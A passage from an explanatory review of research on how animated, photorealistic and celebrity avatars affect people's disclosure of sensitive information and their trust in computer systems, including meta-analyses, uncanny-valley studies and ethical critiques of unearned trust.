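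A trial at the University of Auckland repeated the comparison with a modern "digital human". According to its entry in the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry, three groups of adults aged 18 to 35 completed a short clinical assessment with an online questionnaire, a typed chatbot or the digital human. MedPath's summary, *Computer's human-likeness and its effects on willingness to disclose health-relevant information*, reports mixed results. On questions about loneliness, the digital human got the most socially desirable answers and the questionnaire the fewest. More people declined to answer at least one sensitive question from the digital human than from the chatbot. But people also disclosed more about a recent stressful event to the digital human than to either alternative. The groups didn't differ on sexual risk behavior, recent conflicts or sadness.

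In interviews afterward, people in all three groups said they found it easier to answer sensitive questions from a digital system than from a real person, because they worried less about being judged. But some who met the digital human said they felt social pressure while answering, which nobody in the other two groups reported. Participants rated the typed chatbot as more humanlike than the digital human, and these ratings did not explain the differences in disclosure. If the face made people guarded, it probably did not do so by making the system seem more like a person.

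Studies with simpler figures have found little of this effect, or the opposite. Kang and Morie (2013) asked 294 people online about breaches of social norms, such as lying. Some answered a text questionnaire and others answered a character with no facial expressions, and neither group's answers were more flattering overall. In an experiment described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, people disclosed more to a chatbot with a small stylized photo of a woman than to versions with a drawing of a robot or a plain circle. A still portrait beside a chat window may make the conversation friendlier without creating much sense of being watched.

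Schuetzler and colleagues avoided the problem of the voice by adding an animated face to a typed chat. Of the 165 students they analyzed, 114 chatted with a program, and the others filled in an online survey or sat across from a human interviewer. The program began with small talk, which the researchers also varied. If a student mentioned swimming, one version replied that water sports are fun and asked how often the student went. The other version asked what else the student enjoyed, regardless of the student's answer. All versions then asked the same questions about alcohol, diet and exercise.

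| Group | Drinks in a typical week | Days drunk in the past month |
|---|---|---|
| Human interviewer | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Online survey | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| All chatbot versions | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot with relevant small talk | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Chatbot with generic small talk | 5.9 | 4.2 |

Students reported less drinking to the human than to the chatbots, as expected. They also reported less to the chatbot that seemed to follow what they said than to the generic one. In the main analysis, which combined the two drinking questions, this second difference was significant and the effect of the face was not. The estimates for adding a face were less reported drinking with the generic chatbot (−0.32 in standardized units) and slightly more with the relevant one (+0.23). With so few people in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It was also a weak test of a talking face,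 because the face was a looping animation that neither spoke nor reacted to what students typed.

The small-talk result is a bigger problem for the USC account. Relevant follow-up questions are supposed to build rapport and so help people open up, but people reported less drinking when the system asked such questions. Schuetzler and colleagues suggest that a system that seems to understand an answer also seems able to judge it. In *Beyond Words*, a later study using written scenarios, Richardson and Schuetzler found that relevant replies generally increased disclosure, but not among people who tend to give socially desirable answers or who are especially sensitive. Relevant replies may therefore relax some people but make others more guarded.

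### Removing the face and keeping the voice

The best evidence that a face itself inhibits people comes from experiments that compare a talking face with a voice alone. *Why Do Survey Respondents Disclose More When Computers Ask the Questions?* (Lind, Schober and colleagues, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment with 235 respondents and four kinds of interview. One group met a human interviewer face to face, and another heard only that interviewer's recorded voice, as in ACASI. The other two groups heard the same voice from an animated interviewer, whose face moved more in one version than in the other. The researchers captured the movements from the human interviewer's face.

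Lind and colleagues identified ten questions that people had answered differently in face-to-face and voice-only interviews, generally disclosing more to the voice. They then looked at how people answered the same questions from an animated interviewer. On most of the ten, people disclosed more to the voice alone than in any of the other three formats. People with an animated interviewer were also answering a computer rather than a person, so using a computer was not enough to produce the usual gain in candor. Lind and colleagues concluded that the gain depends on the absence of a face.

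The choice of questions weakens this evidence a little. Suppose the voice-only group happened to contain more heavy drinkers. A question about drinking would then show a gap between the voice-only and face-to-face groups, so it would be selected as one of the ten. The same heavy drinkers would also make the voice-only group look more candid than the groups with animated interviewers. If chance were the whole explanation, the results for animated interviewers would on average fall halfway between those for the other two formats. Chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because many other surveys have found that people admit more to a recorded voice than to an interviewer. But the selection probably exaggerates how much an animated face reduces candor.

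*Using computer automated systems to conduct personal interviews* (Pickard and Roster, 2020) tested the idea by randomly assigning 158 students to answer open-ended questions from a voice-only computer interviewer, an animated humanlike agent or a human. The study measured disclosure using the students' own reports and trained judges' scores. Students in the voice-only group disclosed significantly more than those in the other two groups combined. Disclosure to the agent and to the human did not differ significantly.

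Pickard and Roster concluded that the mere presence of a human face can inhibit disclosure. But they combined the agent and human groups, which makes the result hard to interpret. If average disclosure scores were 10 for the voice, 9 for the agent and 7 for the human, the two faces would average 8. That is 2 points below the voice, even though the animated face lowered disclosure by only 1. The agent and human groups did not differ significantly, but a comparison between groups of about 53 would often fail to detect a difference smaller than half a standard deviation. Comparing the voice directly with the agent would give better evidence about avatars.

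Nicole Krämer and colleagues found something similar with a harmless question in an earlier experiment, which Kang and Morie describe. A television guide asked people to choose between an educational documentary and an entertaining program. People were more inclined to make the respectable choice, the documentary, when a humanlike figure asked than when the question came as text or sound alone.

These experiments don't establish why the face inhibited people, who may have felt they had an audience or may have disliked the animation. Lind and colleagues found signs that people's comfort might explain some of the differences between formats. *Comprehension and engagement in survey interviews with virtual agents* adds that respondents in Lind's experiment had opposite emotional reactions to the same animated interviewer, and that these reactions were associated with their willingness to disclose.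 In the newer experiment reported there, people found interviewers with more facial animation less natural and less comfortable to deal with, although they also smiled at them and acknowledged them more. Better graphics should reduce the problem if discomfort with crude animation was the main cause, but could make it worse if people were responding to an audience.

### Repeated use over weeks

In her dissertation, *Social Desirability Bias and Engagement in Systems Designed for Long-Term Health Tracking* (2013), Laura Vardoulakis concluded that impression management increased over time with an animated agent, rather than fading as people got used to the face, and decreased with text. Her evidence comes mainly from a small experiment that she had published under the name Pfeifer in *Is the Media Equation a Flash in the Pan?* (Pfeifer and Bickmore, 2011).

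The 25 participants, nearly all women and aged 55 to 68, wore pedometers for six weeks. Each day they could log in and talk to an animated exercise counselor for about ten minutes. At the end of each conversation, the system asked how many minutes they had walked the day before. For 13 people the counselor asked this question aloud, and for the other 12 it appeared as text.

Pfeifer and Bickmore inferred impression management from when people logged in. Participants were more likely to log in after a day with more steps, as if they preferred to have something good to report. Over the six weeks, this tendency grew in the group that answered the counselor and faded in the group that answered on-screen text (p = .014 for the difference in trend). The measure is ingenious but fragile. Both groups had to talk to the same counselor before they reached the final question, so the format of that one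 question seems unlikely to have changed who logged in. With only 25 people, a few unusual participants could also create such a pattern.

Vardoulakis then ran a larger trial, in which 375 people could report on their drinking once a week for 16 weeks, either to an agent called Tanya or through text. The two groups gave similar answers to most questions about how much they drank. They differed most clearly in how many drinks they considered moderate for themselves. The text group averaged about 3.8, and the agent group averaged 0.72 fewer (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.29 fewer). This difference was present in the first week and persisted.

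The trial gave only weak evidence that guardedness grows. People who answered Tanya reported taking more precautions over time when they drank, such as eating first or pacing themselves, while the text group reported taking fewer. But the confidence interval for the difference in trend included zero (−0.016 to 0.215 per week). Participation also fell sharply, from 81% in the first week to 31% in the second and 5% in the last.

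Dropout may be more informative than the answers of the people who stayed. Among people who used text, drinkers completed more weekly sessions than non-drinkers. Among those who used the agent, drinkers completed fewer than non-drinkers, and the heavier drinkers completed the fewest. People can manage the impression they make by staying away, as Pfeifer and Bickmore's walkers may have done on lazy days, or by declining to answer a question, as some participants in Auckland did. Researchers who count only the answers they receive will miss this.

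### Photorealistic interviewers and medical chatbots in 2026

The figures in most of these experiments look dated now, but *Talking surveys* (Krajcovic, Demcak and Kuric, 2026) used photorealistic avatars from the company HeyGen, with a language model that wrote follow-up questions. Eighty adults in the United Kingdom completed a questionnaire about either their personality or everyday lapses of memory and attention. Half discussed some of their answers aloud with an avatar they had picked, and the other half typed to a chatbot that used the same language model.

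People's answers were about twice as long when they spoke to the avatar (29 words) as when they typed to the chatbot (14 words). The spoken answers contained slightly more self-disclosures, meaning distinct personal topics or facts (1.68 compared with 1.32), but the difference was not significant (p = .069). People used roughly 17 words per disclosure when speaking and 11 when typing. Answers to the avatar also carried more information by the researchers' measure, but not after adjusting for length. Speaking is faster than typing, and people tend to ramble when they speak, so speech rather than the face could explain most of these differences.

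Krajcovic and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the face from the voice, because HeyGen's system did not allow it. They also didn't test whether a face makes people more guarded, and treated a bias toward flattering answers as an established drawback of using one. Their questions were mild, about things like forgetting names or keeping things tidy, and they didn't count embarrassing admissions. The results show that a current avatar can get long answers to everyday questions, but provide little evidence about what people would tell it about drugs or debts. The three researchers work for UXtweak, which sells survey tools and supplied the participants, so they have an interest in the method. They nevertheless reported unfavorable satisfaction results. Of the 40 people who had talked to an avatar, 18 said they would rather use text and 13 said they would stay with the avatar.

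The medical chatbot experiment from the same year, *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, is harder to fit into either view. Its participants only imagined the consultation, which ended with a question about whether they ever saw or heard things that others don't. The three groups did not differ significantly in how uninhibited they felt (F(2,370) = 1.63, p = .197), and adjusting for age and gender did not change that result (F(2,368) = 1.66, p = .192).

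But willingness to disclose did differ, with or without the adjustment. Average willingness was 4.78 for the doctor in person, 4.23 for the doctor by computer and 3.85 for the chatbot. The chatbot's score was significantly lower than that of the doctor in person, a fairly large gap (d = 0.59), but not significantly lower than that of the doctor by computer. So people were most willing to disclose where it would have been most obvious that someone was listening. The researchers suspect that people trust a doctor more with medical secrets, though they did not measure trust or privacy concerns. The study did not include an animated face, and participants reported only whom they thought they would tell.

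### How far the two views conflict

The table shows what differed between the groups in each study. "Belief" means whether people thought they were dealing with a person or software.

| Study | What differed | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sproull and colleagues | Face and voice together | Career interview | More flattering answers to the face |
| Lind and colleagues | Face, with the same voice; one group had a live interviewer | Sensitive survey questions | Most disclosure to voice alone |
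| Pickard and Roster | Face; one group had a live interviewer | Open-ended | More disclosure to voice alone than to agent and human combined |
| Schuetzler and colleagues | Face and relevance of small talk (rapport) | Numerical | Less reported drinking after relevant small talk; no clear effect of face |
| Auckland trial (MedPath) | Face and voice together | Closed and open-ended | More flattering answers about loneliness; longer account of a stressful event |
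| Vardoulakis | Animated agent or text | Weekly alcohol survey | Fewer drinks called moderate; most amounts similar |
| Krajcovic and colleagues | Face and voice together | Open-ended, mild | Longer answers; no clear difference in disclosures |
| *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* | Belief and setting, all imagined | One sensitive question | Most willing with a doctor in person |
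| USC belief experiment (2014) | Belief, with the same face | Spoken interview | Less fear when told it was software |
| USC studies of soldiers (2017) | Face, voice, rapport and question format together | Spoken interview or form | More symptoms in the interview, clearly so only in the smaller study |

Much of the conflict arises because the experiments made different comparisons. USC's 2014 experiment suggests that people feel safer with a face when they think software, rather than a person, controls it. Lind's experiment suggests that they disclose even more to a voice without a face. Both can be true, and a clinic could reasonably conclude that a virtual interviewer is better than a stranger watching through a camera but worse than a voice recording.

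On present evidence, people probably give longer answers to avatars because of speech and follow-up questions, which a designer could provide without a face. The Auckland results and the studies of soldiers seem to show that faces suit open-ended questions, where rapport matters, while plain forms and voices suit embarrassing questions with short answers. But in those studies the face came with speech, and people say more when they speak. Pickard and Roster also asked open-ended questions, and when the alternative also had a voice, the version without a face had the advantage.

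Studies still disagree about how rapport affects disclosure. USC's researchers found that well-timed nods and murmurs drew out more personal information, while Schuetzler's team found that well-chosen replies led people to admit to less drinking. The studies tested different behaviors and used different measures, and a person can tell a good listener more about their life while still underreporting how much they drink.

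### Amount of disclosure and its truth

Most of these studies had nothing to check the answers against. Assuming that more admissions mean more honesty is less safe when students report their drinking than when adults report cocaine use. Schuetzler and colleagues note that students below the legal drinking age may exaggerate how much they drink if they think it will impress the person asking. The average age in their experiment was 20.8, just under the legal drinking age in the United States. Some of the extra drinks reported to the less attentive chatbot could have been boasts, or careless answers from students who thought it wasn't listening.

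Pfeifer and Bickmore could check people's answers against pedometer records. The minutes people reported correlated more closely with their recorded steps when an animated counselor asked (r = 0.75) than when the question appeared as text (r = 0.50). People may have answered the counselor more carefully or thought longer about their answers. The experiment therefore suggests both that impression management grows with a face and that people report more accurately to one.

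The two findings are compatible, since people could choose to report on flattering days and still report those days accurately. A correlation also misses some kinds of dishonesty. If everyone added 20 minutes to every walk, the correlation with their steps would not change. The published confidence intervals (0.69 to 0.81 and 0.40 to 0.59) are also far too narrow for groups of 13 and 12. They appear to have been calculated as if every daily report were independent, although the reports came from the same few people.

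Vardoulakis's later trial hints at the opposite. Among the 58 people who filled in a questionnaire at the end, those who had used text rated their own honesty slightly higher than those who had answered Tanya (5.85 compared with 5.4 out of 6). However, these people were judging the honesty of their own answers, and they made up only about 15% of the original participants.

No experiment in the table used the four-group design, which varies both whether a face is present and whether people believe a person or only software is listening. The most informative comparison would be among people told that only software was listening, because a face should make them admit less if it suggests an observer and more if it builds rapport. An experiment by Astrid von der Pütten and colleagues came fairly close. As Krajcovic and colleagues summarize it, people shared more when a virtual figure behaved more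 realistically, whether they took it for a person or a program. But this finding concerns the figure's behavior, so it doesn't show whether people would have shared more with no figure at all.

The experimenters would need to choose carefully what they tell participants about the listener, because the idea of a hidden stranger made USC's participants more fearful, while Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, found that cues to a human partner increased disclosure. The experiment would also have to be large. If the face lowered disclosure by 0.4 standard deviations among people who thought only software was listening, and not at all among the others, reliably detecting that difference would take about 800 people, 200 in each of the four groups. That is more than three times as many as Lind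 and colleagues had.

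## The view that a face changes impressions more than behaviour

Experiments on disclosure have had conflicting results about whether a face relaxes people or inhibits them. One possible reason is that a face has little effect on behaviour, so chance or other differences between the groups determine the result of a small study. On this view, people may call a system with a face friendlier or more lifelike, but they mostly act as they would if it had no face. The evidence for this view comes largely from meta-analyses, which convert the results of many studies to a common scale and average them.

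### Ratings, performance and memory

*A meta-analysis of the impact of the inclusion and realism* (Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen, 2007) compared interfaces with and without a humanlike figure. It summarized 46 studies informally and pooled the results of 25 statistically. Effects were significantly larger on ratings, such as questionnaire answers, than on behavior, such as task performance and memory. Adding a face also made more difference than animating a figure to behave more realistically.

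Across studies, adding a face explained about 2.5% of the variance in results. Variance measures how widely people's scores spread out, so other things accounted for the remaining 97.5%. The percentage makes the effect look smaller than it is, because variance is in squared units. Its square root is the correlation (r) between having a face and the result, and for groups of equal size r converts to d, the difference between the averages in standard deviations:

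r = √0.025 ≈ 0.16

d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²) ≈ 0.32

By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's convention, an r of 0.10 is small, 0.30 is medium and 0.50 is large. Suppose people without the face average 50 on a test, and about two-thirds of them score between 40 and 60. People with the face would average about 53. The two sets of scores would overlap by 87%, and a random person from the face group would outscore a random person from the other group about 59% of the time. This difference would be too small to notice by watching a few users, but it is about as large as the average effect of computer forms on disclosure.

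The 2.5% figure combines ratings with behavior, so the effect on behavior alone is presumably smaller. Part of the difference between the effects on ratings and behavior may come from how researchers measure them. People who are asked how sociable a program seemed, just after meeting its animated character, can guess what the experimenter hopes to hear. A memory test gives no such hint, and the result depends heavily on how good the person's memory is.

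Performance and memory are also a narrow sample of behavior. People can choose to admit something embarrassing, accept a recommendation or keep talking because a face is pleasant, but they can't choose to remember more. The 2007 results are therefore good evidence that a face does little for learning and task performance, but weaker evidence about how it affects these choices.

A more optimistic survey from the same year, *Enhancing Human-Computer Interaction with Embodied Conversational Agents* (Foster, 2007), found that an agent with appropriate nonverbal behavior improved the interaction in almost all of the studies reviewed. The average effect could still be small, because an agent might improve most interactions only slightly. Some of the reviewed studies compared versions of the same agent with each other.

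### Virtual humans for patients

*Computer-Controlled Virtual Humans in Patient-Facing Systems* (Chattopadhyay, 2020) pooled 26 studies with about 1,400 participants. The virtual humans encouraged people to exercise, explained medical documents and tried to improve the mood of people with depression, among other tasks. On average they did better than the alternatives by 0.17 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.29), which means a randomly chosen patient from the virtual human group would do better than one from the comparison group about 55% of the time.

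Results varied widely around this average. The true effect in a new study would probably fall between −0.55 and 0.88 (the 95% prediction interval). If the true effects follow a bell curve, roughly three in ten are below zero, meaning the virtual human did worse than the alternative.

Chattopadhyay compared virtual humans' effects on attitudes with their effects on health and found no significant difference (p = .762). This is only weak evidence against the view that they change attitudes more, because just 9 of the 26 studies focused on attitudes, and many of the health outcomes, such as mood and quality of life, were also questionnaire ratings. There were too few studies to estimate effects on individual outcomes, such as exercise or depression.

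The review also can't isolate the effect of the face. Only 5 of the 26 studies compared a virtual human with another conversational agent, such as a text chatbot or a voice. The rest compared one with ordinary care, such as a visit to a therapist or standard educational materials. The review also includes USC's comparison of a virtual interviewer with the military's health questionnaire. Chattopadhyay concluded that it was too early to tell how much of the benefit came from humanlike appearance.

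### A face compared with other human cues

Designers can also make a machine more humanlike through its voice, wording or movements. Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, pooled 44 effects of such cues on trust, from studies with 4,147 participants. They defined robots broadly and searched for studies of chatbots and virtual assistants as well as physical machines. The table gives their correlations, and its last column converts them with the formula above.

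| Cue | Example of the comparison | Effect on trust (r) | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Humanlike or machinelike body | 0.10 to 0.12 | 0.20 to 0.24 |
| Voice | Human or machine voice | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Face | With or without eye gaze | 0.17 to 0.28 | 0.35 to 0.58 |
| Language | Humanlike or plain wording | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Movement | Smooth or jerky | 0.20 to 0.31 | 0.41 to 0.65 |

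Some studies reported only that a result was not significant. Xu and colleagues got the lower figures by counting these results as zero and the higher ones by leaving them out. Looking human had the smallest effect on trust, about half that of humanlike wording. A face's behaviour, such as meeting the user's gaze, seems to matter more than how human the figure looks.

The paper's abstract reports "medium-to-large-sized effects" from facial and movement cues, which overstates the case for faces. The only large effect for a face (r = 0.69) was on social presence, not trust, and came from a single study of 24 people. The meta-analysis also left out studies that measured trust by behaviour, so it shows only how these cues affect ratings.

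Newer experiments suggest that a face doesn't reliably improve even ratings of trust. *Facial expressions in conversational AI* (2025) compared chatbots with and without changing facial expressions. The expressions strengthened people's emotional connection with the chatbot but did not improve trust or the quality of its advice.

*Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) tested a language-model system with either a voice alone or a virtual human. Average trust was 7.5 out of 10 for the voice and 7.05 for the virtual human. Participants also rated the voice more effective (8.15 compared with 7.2). These are simple averages, so they don't establish that the virtual human did harm, but they give no sign that it helped.

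*A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (2025) tested a medical avatar and found that, of its features, the written text of its answers at the bottom of the screen contributed most to trust and its hospital uniform contributed least. The text may have helped simply because the speech was sometimes hard to hear.

### The uncanny valley

A face can also make a worse impression than no face. In 1970, the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to a machine as it becomes more humanlike, until it looks almost human. It then strikes them as eerie, and their liking drops sharply. Their liking recovers once they can hardly tell the machine from a real person. Mori called the drop the uncanny valley. His graph of the effect was hypothetical, and evidence for the valley is still mixed.

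The best-supported explanation is that people react to mismatched features, such as artificial eyes in an otherwise human face. A mismatch between face and voice may have a similar effect. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment by Gong and Nass (2007) in which people were less willing to disclose private information to an agent with a humanlike face and a machine voice, or the reverse.

Another explanation is that a realistic figure raises expectations that its behavior doesn't meet. *Wait for It* (2026) cites an early experiment by Nowak and Biocca that fits this idea. People felt more social presence when they saw an image of their partner than when they saw none, but they felt more with a less humanlike image than with a highly humanlike one.

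*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of the uncanny valley and trust, 41 of which tested whether one affected the other. Going by each study's own interpretation of its findings, 17 found a direct effect and 24 found an effect that was indirect or depended on circumstances, with 10 studies counted in both groups. Another 10 found no effect. These counts show that eeriness sometimes reduces trust, but not by how much. They are also weak evidence of how often avatars seem eerie, because the review generally selected studies in which at least one figure did.

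The strongest evidence of a direct effect came from Mathur and Reichling (2016). They showed people pictures of robot faces and asked how much of $100 in virtual money they would entrust to each robot. People entrusted less to robots whose faces fell into the uncanny valley, so the eeriness affected their decisions as well as their ratings. However, the participants had little information besides the face, whereas someone who has used a system for a week also knows whether its answers were good.

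In another study, of 119 people, Kim (2022) found that hyperrealistic avatars seemed creepier than cartoonish ones but no less trustworthy. Age may matter too. Tu and colleagues (2020) asked 255 people to rate robot faces and found the usual drop in trust among young and middle-aged adults, but among people aged 60 to 87, trust kept rising as the faces became more humanlike.

In 42 of the 53 studies, participants only looked at pictures or recordings, or read transcripts, rather than having a conversation. Forty-six studies measured trust, or something related to it, only through self-reports. None directly measured trust through behaviour in a live interaction.

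*The uncanny valley effect in embodied conversational agents* (2025) tried to avoid this problem by reviewing only interactive studies. It found 29, with 4,153 participants in total, and marked 8 as showing the effect and 21 as unclear. One of the 8 is the experiment in which survey respondents found interviewers with more facial animation less natural. In another, participants who found a character uncanny kept making eye contact with it, as this view predicts.

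The reviewers rated 17 of the studies as weak, 12 as moderate and none as strong. Many studies didn't account well enough for differences between participants, such as how anxious they were or whether they had used such agents before, and nearly half gave little information about people who dropped out. If the people who found an avatar most disturbing dropped out, the remaining ratings would understate how eerie it was. None of the studies followed users over time, so the review can't show whether the unease wears off.

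Some of the newest evidence on realism points against an uncanny valley. *Impact of virtual avatar appearance realism on perceptual interaction experience* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 13 studies with 2,343 participants. People rated highly realistic avatars as more trustworthy than cartoonish ones by 0.55 standard deviations, though the confidence interval was wide (0.01 to 1.09). None of the differences in eeriness were statistically significant, although the abstract says that avatars of medium realism seemed the eeriest. The estimate comparing medium with low realism (−0.16) appears to show that medium-realism avatars seemed less eerie.

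### Fluent language models and near-photographic faces

The view rests mainly on studies of systems that could barely converse. Chattopadhyay's review covered 34 articles about simple virtual humans for health interventions. In 27 of them, the figure spoke prepared lines in a synthetic voice, with matching gestures, and patients chose their replies from a menu. By contrast, *EmbodiedHead* (2026) presents an animated head for language models that reacts both while listening and while speaking.

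More fluent language could strengthen or weaken the effect of a face. People are likely to be disappointed when a limited program has a human face, and a fluent model largely removes that problem. But a fluent model may already seem attentive through text or voice alone, which leaves less for a face to add. The peer-support ratings fit the second possibility, although a few averages aren't enough to show which is right.

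The finding that a face changes impressions more than behavior is the most likely to hold up, because it doesn't depend on poor graphics. People can like a face and still judge advice on its merits. Alipour and colleagues cite an experiment by Kulms and Kopp (2019) in which people reported more trust in humanlike agents, but how much they actually trusted the advice during the task depended on its quality. Recent experiments on persuasion and wrong advice test for the same gap with modern systems.

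The 2007 finding that realism adds less than the face itself is much less secure. Yee and colleagues studied animation that was more realistic by the standards of the time, when no designer could give a live agent a near-photographic face. Tao's estimate for realistic appearance is larger than Yee's for adding a face. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because Tao's covers only ratings, but they make it unsafe to assume that better graphics will have little effect on trust.

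The small average effect on behavior may hold for tasks like those in the old studies, such as remembering a lesson, but it can't be generalized to companion apps or to advisers that people consult every day. Sessions in the interactive studies of the uncanny valley lasted 11 minutes on average, so those studies missed any effects that build up over weeks.

### Why a small average can matter

A small shift in the average can cause a large proportional change in rare behaviour. Suppose 5% of users would follow a piece of harmful advice from a system without a face, and users' inclination to follow it varies along a bell curve. If a face increased everyone's inclination by only 0.1 standard deviations, the share who followed the advice would rise from 5% to about 6.1%. Among 100 million users, that would be 1.1 million more people. By the same arithmetic, an avatar that made patients slightly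 more likely to take their medication could help many of them.

A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. If a face had no effect on nine people out of ten and moved the tenth by one standard deviation, the average effect would be 0.1 standard deviations. In a trial with 50 people in each group, only about five of those who saw the face would be affected, and the difference between the groups would probably not be statistically significant.

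Responses to humanlike AI differ between groups of people. Chattopadhyay describes research in which people with low literacy were more satisfied when a virtual human explained a medical document than when a person did. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025) found that humanlike design made people see more human qualities in AI, but its effects on engagement and trust differed around the world.

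The people most at risk may be missing from the evidence. The review of interactive studies excluded research on people with psychological disabilities, including autism and dementia, because they might perceive the agents differently. This was a sensible way to get a cleaner average, but that average can't show that a face is harmless for these people.

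## The view that a face wins trust the system has not earned

Critics of talking faces can accept that a face adds only a little trust on average. They object that the added trust has nothing to do with how well the system works or whose interests it serves. Their argument has five steps:

1. People judge character from faces, quickly and without meaning to.
2. The company that builds a system can give it any face it likes.
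3. The same face can go on an accurate system or an inaccurate one, and on an honest company's product or a dishonest one's. It therefore carries no information about accuracy, motives or how the company handles data.
4. Trust is warranted only if it follows those things.
5. Any trust that the face adds is therefore unwarranted.

### How people judge faces and companies choose them

People assess a face in as little as a tenth of a second, according to Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*, which describes two experiments with still pictures. In one, 169 people distinguished real faces from AI-generated ones with 58.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In the other, a new group rated how trustworthy 96 faces looked on a scale from 1 to 7. Real faces averaged 4.03, faces from an older kind of image generator 4.36 and faces from a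 newer kind 4.70. People had found the newer faces less realistic than the older generated ones, so realism doesn't explain why they looked the most trustworthy.

These were first impressions of pictures, with nothing at stake, but they suggest that a company can generate a face that looks more trustworthy than the average real person's.

Alan Dennis, who studies digital humans at Indiana University, says that they "can look and sound like anyone", Fierce Network reports. Companies that work with him first ask whether the figure should be male or female. He says that Americans of both sexes prefer a woman, that the best apparent age is the mid-30s, and that people want a figure of their own race. Customers have these preferences regardless of how good the service is.

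The third step is a claim about probability. Suppose a user believes that 80% of AI services deserve trust, and then meets one with a warm, friendly face. By Bayes' rule,

P(trustworthy | face) = P(face | trustworthy) × P(trustworthy) ÷ P(face)

If 30% of good services and 30% of bad ones use such a face, the chance that the service is good is still 80%, and the user has learned nothing from the face. If 60% of good services and 30% of bad ones use it, the chance rises to 89%, and a little extra trust would be reasonable. A lifelike face may once have been evidence of a good service, because only a well-funded company could afford one. Developers can now pick a photorealistic avatar from a stock library, so users can infer little from the face, even about the company's budget.

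Unwarranted trust does not always lead to harm. Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, treat humanlike features as a hazard, a condition that makes later harm possible, like a wet floor. They held focus groups with 30 American technology workers in late 2023 and found that the workers were filling gaps in guidance with their own partial knowledge. The industry had no accepted standards for identifying or reducing such hazards.

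### False beliefs and simulated care

Ethicists disagree about what is wrong with winning trust in this way. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 ethical works on humanlike chatbots, most of them from 2025. These works discuss faces and avatars alongside other cues, including wording and voice.

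Marchegiani thinks the main problem is false beliefs and their effect on autonomy, people's ability to govern their own lives. For example, someone who tells an app about a divorce because they think it cares has made a choice based on a false belief, whatever the designers intended. Marchegiani doubts that this always counts as deception, since deception may require an intention to mislead. An advantage of this account is that critics don't have to prove what a company intended.

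The view is harder to apply to people who hold no false belief. Iowa State University quotes Lingyao Yuan, who studies digital humans there, as saying that people may know a figure is artificial while their "unconscious response might still treat it like a human". Nass makes a similar point. If a face raises trust in this way, telling users that the figure is artificial won't remove the effect. The critic then has to object that the face influences people without engaging their judgment.

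Other authors do speak of deception, especially where a system simulates care. According to Ferrario and colleagues, Bakir and colleagues ask whether simulated empathy is inherently deceptive and, if not, when it might be acceptable. They allow for gray areas because cultures differ over which deceptions they tolerate. In another paper, on companion apps, Bakir and McStay discuss "dishonest anthropomorphism", in which designers deliberately exploit people's tendency to see human qualities in things. They object when this blurs fiction and reality and so helps a company exploit its users, but they accept an illusion that users enter knowingly, such as for entertainment, if nobody means them harm.

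Zargham and colleagues are more cautious. They warn about systems that seem emotionally responsive but hide a commercial aim, such as collecting data, and they advise against deceptive emotional bonds even for a good cause, such as encouraging people to give to charity.

Consent may not settle the matter either. A user can accept that an avatar's smile is make-believe without realizing that it makes them spend more or reveal more, and so without agreeing to the company using it that way.

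Ferrario and colleagues conclude that simple human-like features that make a system easier to use may be acceptable, but that simulated expertise, empathy or friendship needs a stronger justification. By this standard, a sympathetic face on a therapy app is a more serious matter than a cartoon that reads out train times. Only six of the 22 works reported empirical studies, so this literature offers more explanation of why unearned trust would be wrong than evidence of how often it occurs.

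### Celebrity faces on the same service

An experiment can show that a face wins unearned trust only if it changes the appearance and keeps the service the same. *Celebrity-as-a-Service* (Yuan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this in two experiments with digital twins, avatars that copy a particular person. It compared customer service agents that resembled a celebrity with agents that did not. The likeness did not change what the agent could do, but people judged the celebrity twin more capable, benevolent and trustworthy, engaged with it more, and reacted less badly when it made mistakes. The effect on trust appeared whether a person or an AI controlled the twin.

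An earlier conference paper from the same line of research, *Celebrity at Your Service*, used a digital Hugh Jackman. It measured trust through ratings of ability, benevolence and integrity, which correspond closely to the accuracy, motives and honesty that critics say a face can't reveal. The celebrity agent scored higher on all three, and customers said they were more willing to use the service. They were also more forgiving of its mistakes. Whether an AI or a person was in control did not change how much a mistake damaged trust.

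These results fit the critics' argument well, but they are more about the effect of fame than the effect of having a face. Both kinds of agent were digital humans, so the experiments can't show whether people would have trusted a voice or a text box less. A celebrity twin may also copy the star's voice.

The finding about mistakes needs careful interpretation. In one study, participants watched a video of a digital celebrity making a mistake (Indiana Daily Student, 2023). People forgive an error more easily when it has wasted somebody else's time or money, so a customer with a wrong bill might be less forgiving.

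A celebrity's face could also be some real evidence of quality, a little like a brand name, because a star with a reputation to protect might refuse to license their likeness for a bad product. But this works only if the star agreed to the use and checked the product, and customers can't see either from the avatar. *Celebrity Digital Humans in Customer Service*, from the researchers' own group at Indiana University, promotes the commercial possibilities but also acknowledges concerns about manipulating users.

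### Identical rejections from different avatars

In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary faces in a setting where people had more reason to look for unfairness. They analyzed data from 215 adults in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States who did a simulated job interview for a customer support role. The interviewer was one of four photorealistic avatars: a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman. All four had similar professional dress and the same voice settings. The participants all identified as Black or white and as men or women, so each avatar matched a participant on race, gender, both or neither.

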